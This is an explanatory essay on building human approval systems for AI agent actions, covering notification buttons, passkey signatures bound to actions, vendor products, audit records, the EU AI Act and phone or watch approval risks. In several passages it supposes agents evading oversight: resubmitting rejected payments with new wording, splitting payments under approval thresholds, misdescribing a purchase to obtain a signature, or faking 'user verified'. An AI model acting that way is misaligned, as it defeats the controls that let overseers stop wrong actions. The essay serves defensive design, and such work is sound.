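A notification can fail without anyone noticing. Even after Slack confirms that it posted a message, the finance lead may not see it because they have muted the channel or lost signal. The approval service should record when it sent the notice and when the approver first opened the request. If the request is still unopened when a reminder is due, the service should send the reminder by a different method, since a second message to a muted channel is no more likely to be seen.

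The conditional update described earlier makes double presses harmless. The service should answer the second press with "You approved this at 9:07", because an error message might make the finance lead think the first press had failed.

Late presses need a reply too. Slack doesn't track the 9:20 deadline for the delivery slot, so the finance lead can still press the button at 9:25. The service refuses the press, but if it only acknowledges Slack's request, their screen doesn't change and they may believe they have booked the slot. The service should replace the message with "Expired at 9:20, no slot booked".

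The service should also remove the buttons as soon as a request closes for any reason. The same request may be in the finance lead's chat, the deputy's chat and an email, so the service needs a list of every copy. In Slack, updating a message with only new text removes the old buttons.

Some old buttons will remain. Slack rejects an edit if the workspace's time limit for edits has passed or if someone has archived the channel. According to Slack's *Modifying messages*, apps also cannot use the update method on ephemeral messages, which only one person sees, so these are a poor choice for approval requests. An email in an ordinary mail program never changes after delivery. When someone presses one of these old buttons, the company has to rely on the conditional update.

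### Floods of prompts and number matching

Many companies let employees confirm a login by pressing "approve" on their phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these prompts by repeatedly trying to log in. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes attackers who send hundreds of prompts in a short time. The user may press "approve" by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because one of them seems legitimate.

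Number matching prevents this by making the user type a number from the login screen into the phone app. During a flood of prompts, that number is on the attacker's screen, so the user cannot approve the login even if they want to. Each prompt has a new number, so sending more prompts does not help the attacker.

CISA (2022) recommends number matching only for organisations that cannot yet use phishing-resistant login. A fake login page can pass the stolen password to the real site, copy the number the site displays and show it to the victim, who then types it into the phone.

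Typing the number is important. In an older method, the phone and the login screen both showed a code, and the user pressed "approve" if they matched. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current edition of its guidelines no longer allows this comparison for out-of-band authentication. The reason given in the draft, which Carpenter (2024) quotes in a public comment, is that users were likely to approve without comparing the codes. CIBA's binding message also relies on people comparing two screens, so a company should not count on it to stop a false prompt.

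Number matching does not help when a request is real but wrong. The request to pay invoice 4471 comes from the company's agent, and the finance lead is looking at the right request, so the numbers would match whether the account belonged to the supplier or a fraudster. On a train, the finance lead's phone would also have to both display the number and accept it. Typing two digits might slow people down enough to make them read the request, but neither CISA nor NIST claims this.

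A company could adapt the idea so that the typed number depends on an outside check. The finance lead would call the supplier's old phone number, ask for the last four digits of the new account and type them in. The service would compare them with those in the stored payment. The page would have to hide those digits until the finance lead typed them, or a hurried person would copy them from the screen. Nobody appears to have tested this with agent approvals, and it would be far too slow for everyday requests.

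Agents can flood approvers with requests too, for example by proposing a rejected payment again with slightly different wording. Since the company controls the approval service, it can limit how many open requests each agent may have and merge identical ones. It can also follow another CISA recommendation and investigate denied prompts. A denied login prompt may mean someone has stolen a password. Similarly, if the finance lead rejects invoice 4471 because the supplier never changed banks, somebody should find out who changed the account and which other payments would go there.

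### Which requests may have an approve button

A notification may include an "Approve" button only if all of these conditions hold:

- A wrong approval would cost little, or the company could easily undo the action.
- The message has room for everything the approver needs to see, and code fills it in from the stored record.
- The approver does not have to check anything elsewhere, such as by phoning a supplier.
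- The message is out-of-band for the agent that made the request, and the platform reports who pressed the button.

Every other request should have an "Open to review" button, which leads to the full page behind a login. For the four requests in the inbox example, the rule gives these results:

| Request | Button | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book a delivery slot | Approve | A mistake costs a small fee |
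| Release a customer's blocked order | Open to review | The company may never be paid |
| Pay invoice 4471 | Open to review | Someone has to phone the supplier, and the money may be lost |
| Delete 200 inactive suppliers | Open to review | The list does not fit in a message |

The customer's order is urgent, so the notice should go out sooner and through more channels, but the review should still happen.

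As with one-time links, most notifications can offer "Reject" even where they cannot offer "Approve". The customer's order is an exception, because accidentally rejecting it could stop a factory. The approval service should use the company's own rules and records to choose the buttons. If the agent chose them, it might describe the payment of invoice 4471 as routine and give it an "Approve" button.

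## Establishing who approved

After a face scan, many systems show a green tick and the words "Approved by the finance lead". The tick could stand for any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched a device | A tap on a phone or security key | Who touched it |
| The device verified an enrolled user | A PIN, fingerprint or face that matches the one on the device | Which of the people who can unlock the device it was |
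| A living person was there | A liveness check, which tries to detect photos, masks and fake video | Whether it was the right person, unless the system also compares the face with a stored one |
| That person meant to authenticate | A deliberate act for each request, such as pressing a button | What they thought they were proving their identity for |
| That person meant to approve this action | A deliberate act on a page that shows the action, tied to its fingerprint | Whether they read and understood the page |

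Gervais describes an agent about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches an employee's face and labels the transfer "human-approved". But the image could be a recording, and even an employee who was present may not have agreed to send this file to this adviser.

### What a passkey proves

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a phone, laptop or security key creates for one website. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user. To log the user in, the website sends a random value called a challenge. The device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the website's database cannot use it to log in.

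Passkeys use the WebAuthn standard. Its third version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became a Recommendation (W3C's term for a finished standard) on 25 August. It defines two tests, and the device includes their results in the data it signs. The test of user presence requires an interaction with the device, usually a touch. The test of user verification requires something that distinguishes one user from another, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. The two tests support the first two claims in the table.

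According to W3C, user verification shows a website that the same user is back, but not who that user is. "The same user" can be several people if they share a device. If the finance lead's phone also accepts their partner's fingerprint, the partner can approve invoice 4471. To avoid this, a company can issue its own keys. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails each employee a security key that already holds a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately.

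The company must also control who can register a passkey. If a fraudster with the finance lead's password can add a new passkey, every signature they make with it will be valid. W3C tells websites not to count a new key's first user verification as proof of identity, because the website has no reason to trust it yet. The company should require an existing passkey or an in-person identity check before it accepts a new passkey.

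A passkey can also exist entirely in software, and an agent that controlled such software could report "user verified" when no person was present. WebAuthn addresses this with attestation, a signed statement about what kind of device created the key, which lets a company accept only hardware it trusts.

Passkeys do protect against phishing, unlike an ordinary login page. The browser lets a passkey work only on the website that registered it, and the device signs the website's address along with the challenge. If a fraudster sends the finance lead to a fake login page, the page gets no signature that the real approval service would accept.

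### Signing the payment instead of the login

In an ordinary login, the device signs a random challenge, so the signature isn't tied to any payment. The approval service can tie it to one by deriving the challenge from the action fingerprint.

1. The finance lead presses "Pay 18,400.00 EUR to the new account". The server generates 32 random bytes, stores them with the request and makes them valid for two minutes.
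2. The server writes a short text in the same fixed format that it uses for fingerprints, and hashes it. The result is the challenge.

```json
{"decision":"approve","fingerprint":"5e1f...c07a","random":"m4Xa...8Rk","request":"req-812"}
```

3. The browser puts the challenge and the website's address into another text, $C$, and passes the hash of $C$ to the phone's passkey software.
4. The phone asks for a fingerprint or PIN. It then computes the signature

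$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(A\,\|\,H(C)\big)$$

where $k$ is the private key, $H$ is SHA-256, $\|$ joins two strings, and $A$ is a block of data that includes the results of the two tests.

5. The server recomputes the challenge from the stored request and checks that $C$ contains it. It also checks the website's address, the two test results and the signature, and that the key belongs to the approver. If everything is right and the two minutes have not passed, the server makes the conditional database update.

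If the agent changes the account after this, the fingerprint changes and the old signature no longer matches. The random bytes stop anyone who knows the request from predicting the challenge, getting the phone to sign it early and holding back the approval until it suits them.

The execution gate can check the signature too, instead of relying on a database entry marked "approved". Then an intruder who can write to the database but does not have the finance lead's phone could not forge an approval. This only works if the gate gets its list of public keys from somewhere the intruder cannot change.

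However, the phone receives no information about the action being approved. Its prompt names the website and the user's account there, and looks the same for a 35-euro delivery slot as for an 18,400-euro payment. An approval based on a false display like the one at Bybit, which a malicious script on the page could cause, would therefore pass every check in step 5. The server could add a hash of the page's text to the challenge, but that would record what the server sent, which may differ from what the finance lead saw.

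### Letting the browser show the payment

In Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C specification, the web page gives the payment details to the browser, which shows them in its own window, where scripts on the page cannot alter them. The browser also adds the details to $C$, so the signature covers them. The bank can then compare the signed amount and payee with the payment it is about to make, which is the same idea as PSD2's dynamic linking.

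As Gervais points out, the specification covers the case of a merchant who gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser. The bank would find the difference when it compared the amounts. The specification is still a Candidate Recommendation Draft, so it is less settled than WebAuthn.

It was designed for online shopping, which limits its use for agents. The browser shows the payee, the total and the card or account that pays. On invoice 4471, the payee's name is the same whether the money goes to the supplier or a fraudster, so the company would have to put the account number in the payee's name. A payment window is also unsuitable for approving the deletion of 200 suppliers or a change to who can open a folder. And the approver still has to trust the browser, because malware that controls it could presumably falsify the window.

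### Intent to authenticate

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guideline SP 800-63B-4, sets a formal rule for the fourth claim. An authentication process demonstrates intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to make it harder for malware to use someone's key without their knowledge. Pressing a button on a security key or re-entering a PIN counts as an explicit response.

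A face scan does not necessarily show that a person meant to authenticate, because a phone's front camera can capture a face while its owner is reading the news. NIST requires a separate act in such cases, like tapping a button. Having unlocked the phone earlier is not enough either. The person may use the same PIN or fingerprint that unlocked it, but must generally enter or scan it again.

The guideline also sets accuracy limits for biometric checks. The system may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 strangers in every demographic group. The target for deliberate fakes is much looser, and tests should show that fewer than 7 percent get through. Face recognition must include fake detection, and voice comparison is not allowed. A company that buys a face check should ask for the rate at which fakes get through as well as the false match rate, since a fraudster who wants 18,400 euros may well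 prepare a fake.

NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. That alternative needs to be strong enough to approve the same action, or a fraudster will choose it.

Step-up authentication requires the same kind of deliberate proof before a sensitive action. NIST describes it as raising the assurance level of a login session, but a session is too broad for approvals. If the finance lead proves their identity for one payment and then leaves the laptop open, a colleague could approve the next payment in the same session. Tying the challenge to one request, as in the steps above, avoids this.

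NIST's highest assurance level also requires a key that cannot leave its device. Many passkeys don't qualify, because they sync between a user's devices through the cloud. The data a device signs shows whether its passkey can be backed up, so a company can accept synced passkeys for small approvals and refuse them for large payments.

None of this establishes the fifth claim. A finance lead who presses a button and scans a fingerprint shows only that they meant to authenticate. To show that they meant to pay this invoice to this account, the company also needs a page that displays the payment accurately and a signature that covers the payment.

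### What the 2026 products sign

In 2026, several companies announced ways to link a person to an agent's action. These methods differ in who signs and whether the signature covers the action.

In September 2026, iProov, which sells face verification, published the **Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS)**. It is openly licensed, and the company calls it experimental. It defines how to tie evidence of a person's approval to a specific action. The evidence can be a face scan or something else. The reference code is incomplete.

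A month later, iProov launched a service based on it. When a company's rules require approval, the service shows a named approver the action and runs a face check. iProov then signs a single-use credential for that exact action, so the credential won't match a payment whose amount or destination has changed.

This design addresses all five claims, but the signature is iProov's, not the approver's. Anyone relying on it has to trust iProov's judgement that the right living person was there, and trust that its page showed the action correctly. Software can generate a convincing video of a face, so the company's slogan that "agents will never have faces" does not support its claim that no agent could produce this proof. The service is only as good as its ability to detect generated videos, which outsiders would have to test.

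AgentPass, from the passwordless login company HYPR, routes agents through a gateway that holds the passwords and keys to a company's tools. For sensitive operations, the gateway prompts the agent's human supervisor to approve with a passkey, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*.

Keeping credentials away from the agent is sound, but Biometric Update does not report what the passkey signs, which determines how much the approval proves. If the challenge depends on the action, the signature ties the supervisor to that action, but if it is an ordinary login challenge, only HYPR's own records connect the supervisor to the action. A buyer can check by asking HYPR to change an argument after an approval and show that the old signature fails.

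*x401*, a protocol from the identity verification company Proof, lets a website demand evidence about the person behind an agent. In Buchner and Agarwal's draft, the website answers the agent's request with a description of the evidence it wants, which the website should sign. The agent passes this description to the person's digital wallet, which returns a credential tied to that website and request. The agent then repeats its request with the credential attached.

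What this proves depends on what the website asks for. In the draft's main example, a bank asks for a credential showing that the person is a financial customer whose identity has been checked to a certain level. That shows who the agent is acting for, but not that they approved any particular action. The website can also issue a token so the agent doesn't have to repeat the proof, and may accept that token for other requests with the same requirements. Tying the proof to a specific agent is optional.

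Proof's own product goes further by having the person sign a mandate that names the agent, the merchant, the kind of action, a maximum amount and a time window, according to its product page, *x401*. The person signs without seeing the individual purchases, so the mandate is a standing permission with limits. In Proof's integration with ChatGPT, the user does review the requested action, and Biometric Update cites Proof's statement that a hardware-protected key signs evidence linking the user's identity to the approved terms. But the agent presents the action to the user. Unless other software displays the terms that the key signs, a mistaken or manipulated agent could describe one purchase and obtain a signature for another.

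Proof also promises a "non-repudiable" record, the same word IBM used. A signature makes it harder for people to deny an approval, but they can still argue that somebody else knew their PIN or that the screen showed something different. A court would have to look at the evidence for either claim.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, has started work on standards for interactions with AI agents. These may eventually make approval products easier to compare.

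### Does it matter who made a careless decision?

Strong proof of identity does not prevent careless decisions. If Anthropic's testers had signed every decision with a passkey, they could still have approved just as many dangerous commands.

Suppose a company wrongly approves 20 payments in a year. In 19 cases the finance lead did not look closely, and in one someone else used the lead's account. A perfect identity check would prevent only that one. It could make mistakes like the other 19 more likely if people treat the identity scan as the check and look less closely at the account number. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, warned of "consent exhaustion" at an industry conference.

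One reply from defenders of strong identity checks is that impersonation is worse than carelessness, even if it is rarer. A careless finance lead still stops some frauds, but a fraudster with the lead's session can approve every payment they want. A security key that requires a touch would stop both the fraudster and an agent that controls the approver's browser, as long as the approver doesn't touch the key for an unexpected request.

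The other reply concerns responsibility. iProov argues that oversight needs a person with the authority to decide, enough context for a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity, as reported in Biometric Update's *iProov warns of accountability vacuum with rise of autonomous AI agents*. Responsibility can also matter legally because, according to Proof's *Introducing x401*, US law permits contracts made by electronic agents if the action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A company that disputes an order its agent placed will want to know whether an employee approved it.

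The first reply is convincing for actions where an impostor could do serious damage. The second is weaker. Approvers may read more carefully when they sign in their own name, but the vendors are guessing and offer no experiment to support this. Attribution can also be unfair. Mitchell and colleagues warned that people take the blame for mistakes in systems that overwhelm them, and a signature makes them easier to blame. If the finance lead signed a page that left out the change of account, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the page.

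Identity checks and better screens therefore solve different problems, and a company with a limited budget should first find out which problem it has. If its approvers miss most of the fraudulent requests it plants as tests, passkeys will not help much.

### The approval record

Holding people responsible is fair only if the company can show what they saw. Suppose the supplier confirms the new account by phone and the finance lead approves the payment. The stored record could look like this:

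```json
{
  "request": "req-812",
  "fingerprint": "5e1f...c07a",
  "shown": {
    "page_version": "payment-14",
    "amount": "18,400.00 EUR",
    "last_account": "BE68 5390 0754 7034",
    "this_account": "DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00",
    "phone_check": "Confirmed by finance lead, 10:31"
  },
  "decision": "approve",
  "person": {
    "employee": "finance-lead",
    "acting_as": "approver",
    "passkey": "key-27",
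    "user_verified": true
  },
  "time": {
    "opened": "2026-10-08T10:24:05+02:00",
    "decided": "2026-10-08T10:34:12+02:00",
    "started": "2026-10-08T10:34:14+02:00"
  },
  "result": {"state": "executed", "bank_reference": "P-99120"}
}
```

The fingerprint covers the payment but not the rest of the page the approver saw, such as the supplier's old account or the consequence statement. The record must therefore include all the values on the page and the version of the template that displayed them. Looking them up later won't work, because by then the new account will be the supplier's usual one and the warning will have disappeared.

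The company should store rejections, edits and expired requests as well as approvals, along with any reason the approver gave. Without the rejections, it cannot calculate the approval rate.

The record should show whether the person acted as the approver or a deputy, which passkey they used and which tests it passed. "User verified" is a more accurate label than "identity confirmed". The company should also keep the signature, the signed data, the random bytes and the public key, so that an auditor can repeat the check after the finance lead has changed phones or left. The company doesn't need to store a fingerprint or face image, because a passkey's biometric check happens on the device.

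A WebAuthn signature doesn't include a time, so the recorded times come from the company's server. If the company expects a dispute, it can have an outside timestamping service confirm them. The time between opening the page and deciding also helps show whether the approver reviewed the request. Ten minutes is long enough for a phone call to the supplier, but two seconds suggests that nobody read the page, unless the approver had opened it before.

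An approval does not prove that a payment happened, so the gate should also record the bank's reference, the error, or a note that the outcome is unknown.

The agent must not be able to change the approval records, and administrators should be able to add corrections but not overwrite entries. The records also show who pays whom and who works when, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

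### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

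Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, and it does not mention passkeys. The closest it comes is a rule for systems that use biometric data to identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 12 requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified the match.

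The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, marking exams and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The list covers an agent that filters job applications but not one that pays supplier invoices. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

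A company that falls under Article 14 should not expect signed approvals alone to satisfy it. Signed approvals can show that a recruiter confirmed each rejection, but the article also requires that the recruiter be in a position to notice a wrong one. Planted test requests would be better evidence of whether the recruiter was.

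## Approving irreversible actions on a phone

The harder an action is to undo, the more a phone should require before it accepts an approval. The company loses only a small fee if the finance lead wrongly approves the 35-euro delivery slot, but it may never recover the money if they wrongly approve invoice 4471.

### When an action counts as irreversible

The cost of undoing an action usually rises with time, and the company also needs time to notice a mistake. Let $C(t)$ be the cost of undoing an action $t$ hours after it ran, $d$ the hours the company takes to notice and correct a mistake, and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost it accepts. In practice, the action is reversible only if

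$$C(d)\le C_{\max}$$

A company that checks its bank account every day can therefore treat more actions as reversible than one that checks it every month.

| Action | How to undo it | How long that works | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email to a customer | Stop it before it leaves; afterwards, send a correction | Seconds | Yes |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the copy | Until the backup expires | No, if the copy is complete and someone can restore it |
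| Making a bank transfer | Cancel it before the bank sends it; afterwards, ask for a recall | Until the recipient moves the money | Usually, once the bank has sent it |
| Publishing a secret | Replace the secret, if possible | Until somebody copies it | Yes |

A follow-up email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't take back a price list sent to a competitor. Deleting a password from a public web page takes seconds, but other people may already have copied it. The company can change the password to prevent further use, but it can't undo what a thief has already done with it. If a customer's medical history leaks, the company can't replace it as it would a password.

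A supplier who receives a transfer by mistake, such as a duplicate payment, will probably return the money, but a fraudster will not. This means recalls tend to fail in the fraud cases that worry the finance lead, who should therefore treat the payment of invoice 4471 as irreversible.

A backup does not always make a deletion or an edit reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

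When a second person edited a file after the agent had changed it, restoring the whole saved copy erased that person's work in all eight tests. A more careful merge removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
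|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing works | Never act alone |

Their software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4, which is a sensible default, but assigning the classes is difficult. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the project's draft labels, and most of the others were stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might see the change, so a company should record these assumptions beside each class.

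*POLAR* (2026) instead scores each way of undoing an action. An exact inverse keeps its full weight $w_a$, while a repair that leaves some loss scores $w_a(1-w_{\text{loss}})$. A repair with a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2 therefore scores 0.8. Effects outside the system score zero. Scores make it easy to set a threshold, but they can look more precise than the estimates behind them.

### Delays and staged runs

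A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't make actions such as sending an email easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes this argument formally for agents that receive new instructions partway through a task. A task's reversibility ratio, $\rho$, is roughly the share of its actions that change nothing or have an exact inverse. A run of $n$ actions contains on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ that the agent cannot exactly undo. With 200 actions and a ratio of 0.95, that is at least ten. The paper proposes changing the tools, for example by adding ways to repair an action or by moving irreversible steps later.

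The simplest such change is a cancellation window, a delay between the approval and the action. If the finance lead approves invoice 4471 at 10:34, the execution gate can wait until 11:04 before it contacts the bank. For those 30 minutes, anyone entitled to withdraw the approval can do so at no cost. The gate's database command needs one more condition:

```sql
  AND  run_after <= now()
  AND  run_before > now()
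```

The approval must also stay valid longer than the delay, or it expires before the gate can use it. When the delay ends, the gate checks the fingerprint and the invoice's status as usual.

A delay helps only if somebody looks at the payment again. The finance lead may notice a slip within a minute, but if a false email convinced them, they will probably still believe it at 11:04. The software should also notify someone who has different information, such as the buyer. It could also text the supplier's old phone number that a payment to a new account is about to go out.

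A staged run starts with a small or reversible part of the action:

| Action | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 200 inactive suppliers | Hide them for 30 days | Delete them |
| Email 12 customers | Email one customer | Email the other 11 |
| Pay a new account | Pay one euro and confirm its arrival by phone | Pay the remaining 18,399 euros |
| Publish a report | Post it on an internal page for a day | Make it public |

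Only the first and last examples are fully reversible until the final stage. Emailing one customer is still irreversible, but a mistake reaches one person instead of twelve. The trial payment works only if the company calls the supplier's old number, because a fraudster would also confirm that the euro had arrived.

For files and database records, the first stage can be saving a copy. The gate should confirm that the copy exists before it runs the action. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated failed copies, their test system fell back to R4 and withheld the edit every time.

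Some actions, such as the customs payment for the fresh fish, may be too urgent to delay. The company then has to rely more on the approver making the right decision.

### What phones and watches do by default

Some notification buttons work on a locked phone. On an iPhone, the developer can prevent this for individual buttons with the *authenticationRequired* option. According to Apple's reference page for the option, the system then asks the user to unlock the device before passing their choice to the app.

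Android has had a similar setting since version 12. When it is on, a locked phone requires authentication before it passes on the button press. When it is off, the operating system determines whether authentication is needed, according to Android Developers' *NotificationCompat.Action.Builder*. The setting has no effect on older versions, so a company cannot rely on it if some of its approvers' phones run them.

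Neither setting helps if someone else picks up the phone while it is unlocked. The app may also be unable to ask for a face scan when someone presses a notification button. In *FaceId authentication from push action*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer had protected a login token with a biometric check and could not read it from a notification button. The phone returned the error "User Interaction required". This is only one report. The problem disappears if the button opens the app, which can then ask for the scan.

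Notifications can also hide buttons and text. An iPhone banner shows only the first two buttons, according to Apple's documentation for *actions*. If an app lists "Approve", "Ask a colleague" and "Reject" in that order, the banner leaves out "Reject". Apple also explains that an app can still show the title when the user has turned off previews, so the finance lead might see "Payment approval" without the amount or the payee.

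Watches need even more care because a hand gesture can trigger a notification's action. Apple (2023) introduced Double Tap, in which the wearer taps index finger and thumb together twice, for moments when the other hand is busy, such as when walking the dog or holding a coffee. If the wearer does this while viewing a notification, the watch triggers the first action that the developer has not marked as destructive, according to Apple's *UNNotificationAction*. That page lists the Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2 as supporting the gesture, and Apple now also lists later models and the SE 3.

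If "Approve" comes first and isn't marked as destructive, the finance lead can send 18,400 euros by tapping two fingers together. A developer could easily omit the mark, because Apple reserves *destructive* for actions that delete user data or change the app irrevocably, and a payment does neither. Marking "Approve" as destructive and leaving "Reject" unmarked would make the gesture reject the payment. Leaving out the approve button is safer still, because it doesn't depend on a gesture rule that Apple may change.

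Inside a watch app, the developer chooses which control responds to the double tap gesture. Apple's *Enabling double tap* explains that the gesture activates this control only if it is on the screen, and otherwise scrolls towards it one page at a time. The scrolling at least brings the text into view first, but users should not be able to approve a payment with a gesture.

The unlock option may not protect approvals made on an Apple Watch. *Titanium.App.iOS.UserNotificationAction*, a documentation page for the third-party Titanium SDK, states that actions on the watch never require authentication. Apple's page for the option does not confirm or contradict this, so developers should test it on a real watch.

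A company can also end up with watch approvals it never planned. According to Android Developers' *Notifications on Wear OS*, Android phones pass notifications on to any paired watch by default, but a developer can keep a notification on the phone by marking it as local-only.

Microsoft removed its login approval app, Authenticator, from the Apple Watch in January 2023. It said the watch was incompatible with the app's security features but did not say which ones, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Authenticator Support for Apple Watch Ends in January* (2022). A few months earlier, Microsoft had added number matching, which requires users to type a number, and typing is awkward on a watch.

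### What a small screen hides

A consequence statement should put the unusual fact first, because phones often show only the beginning of a long notification. The statement for invoice 4471 might be cut to "This payment would send 18,400 euros to an account that…", leaving out that the account is new and the company has never used it.

The request page for the finance lead's phone needs at least five things:

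- **The amount**, with its currency, because it determines how much the company can lose.
- **The payee**, under the name in the company's own records.
- **The changed account**, with the old and new numbers in full.
- **The source of the change**, because a new account number from an email is more suspicious than one the supplier gave in person.
- **The deadline**, so that the finance lead knows whether there is time to phone the supplier or wait for a computer.

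```text
NEW ACCOUNT, NEVER USED BEFORE

Amount      18,400.00 EUR
Payee       Supplier S-208
Old account BE68 5390 0754 7034
New account DE89 3704 0044
            0532 0130 00
Source      Email of 6 October,
            entered by purchasing
Decide by   Friday 9 October, 12:00

[ Call the supplier's old number ]
[ Reject ]
[ Continue to approval ]
```

None of these values may be cut off with an ellipsis. A value too long for one line should wrap, even if that makes the page longer. Developers should test the page with their longest supplier name and the phone's largest text size, because many people who use large text would otherwise see less of the request than their colleagues.

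A phone also makes it harder to compare documents. At a desk, the finance lead can put the invoice, the order and the supplier's email side by side, but on a phone they have to remember one while looking at another. The app should send a request to a larger screen if the approver has to compare long documents, search a long list or open a file the phone can't display properly. Such requests include the deletion of 200 suppliers, most contract changes and any change to sharing permissions that affects dozens of people.

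The request should stay open when this happens. A "Review on my computer" button can move it to the top of the inbox and set a reminder. If the deadline falls before the finance lead reaches a desk, the app should offer to pass the request to the deputy.

The user can handle the payment of invoice 4471 on the phone because the important facts fit on one page and the next step is a phone call. The coding platform GitHub (2026) offers a similar route for code, with notifications that show an agent's progress and link to the full pull request. This is a good way to reach the changes, although a large set would still be easier to review on a computer.

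### Do people decide worse on phones?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how people approve agent actions on phones and on computers. Studies of other tasks offer indirect evidence, but it is mixed.

The closest study, *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), used a phishing exercise in a large organisation. Phone users were as likely as computer users to click a link that showed its address, but more likely to click one whose address was hidden behind text. This suggests that hidden information matters more than the device, which is another reason to show the whole account number.

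*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared phone and computer users in online surveys. On a reflection test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers, phone users answered slightly less analytically on some survey platforms. The two groups made similar mistakes on another reasoning puzzle.

In *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, about 65 to 73 percent of phone users passed a test of whether they had read the instructions, compared with about 93 percent of computer users. The phone users were younger and more often women, so the device may not explain the whole gap. Among those who passed, phone and computer users had almost the same average score on a reflection test. Phones may therefore have more effect on whether people read instructions than on how well they reason after reading them.

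Until a company has tested its approvers with planted requests, it is safer to assume that they read less on a phone and to design for that.

### Six requirements for phone approvals

An approval app should meet these requirements before it lets anyone approve an irreversible action on a phone:

1. **No decision from the lock screen or a watch.** The person holding a locked phone may not be the approver, and a notification is too small for the full request. The only button should be "Open to review".
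2. **The full request comes first.** The approve button should appear at the end of the page, after all the critical fields. The app can't make anyone read them, but it can ensure that nobody approves without opening them.
3. **Approval requires step-up authentication.** Someone else may be holding the unlocked phone. The passkey signature should cover the action fingerprint, as described earlier.
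4. **Refusing is easier than approving.** Once the page is open, one tap should reject the request without another face scan, because a wrong rejection usually costs only a delay.
5. **A second person approves above a threshold.** One person can be tired, deceived or dishonest.
6. **A cancellation window follows the approval.** The approver may notice a mistake only after pressing the button.

The first requirement is stricter than the rule for ordinary notifications, most of which can offer "Reject". Rejecting invoice 4471 from the lock screen would stop the payment but give no reason, and the company needs to know whether to investigate the changed account. An approved payment, however, may be cancellable for only a few minutes, so a notification during that window can have a "Cancel payment" button that works on a locked phone or a watch. If a stranger or an accidental gesture triggers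 it, the payment will only be delayed.

Requiring a second approver has limited benefit. With the Ledger screen described earlier, one person approved 24.2 percent of unsafe requests and 86 percent of legitimate ones. If two people made their mistakes independently, both would approve about 6 percent of unsafe requests, but only about 74 percent of legitimate ones. Their mistakes are rarely independent, though, since a convincing false email can fool both people, and a false display fooled all of Bybit's signers.

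The two approvers should therefore check different things. The finance lead could phone the supplier while the deputy, preferably on a computer, checks the order and who changed the account. The deputy should not see the finance lead's decision before making their own, or each may assume the other was careful.

The threshold has to apply to the total for each payee over a period, such as a week. Otherwise an agent could avoid a 10,000-euro threshold by splitting invoice 4471 into two payments of 9,200 euros. Actions that don't involve money need thresholds too, such as a number of recipients for messages.

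Some actions should be impossible to approve from a phone. PyPI's *agent zap* describes a small tool that sends a coding agent's requests to the user's phone. The tool refuses certain commands outright, such as one that erases the whole disk, and treats no answer as a refusal. If approval is just a tap, an attacker who controls the relay between the phone and the computer could forge it. The developer argues that no cryptographic fix exists, but the computer could detect a forgery if the phone signed each approval with a key that the relay never sees. Blocking the worst commands is still worthwhile, because an attacker can also trick a person into signing.

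### An app with the opposite priorities

Agent Approve (2026) launched an iPhone and Apple Watch app in July for people who run coding agents. The app shows the full command and its context, and the user approves or denies it with one tap. The user can have the app save each decision to build a set of rules. The app works with 14 agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and encrypts messages between the agent and the user's devices.

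Agent Approve's founder, Jim Beno, describes a choice between an agent that sits idle waiting for approval and one that runs without checks and might wipe the home directory. With the app, he says, "I can grab a coffee or walk the dog". Apple also gave coffee and dog walking as examples for Double Tap, but Agent Approve does not say whether its approve button responds to that gesture.

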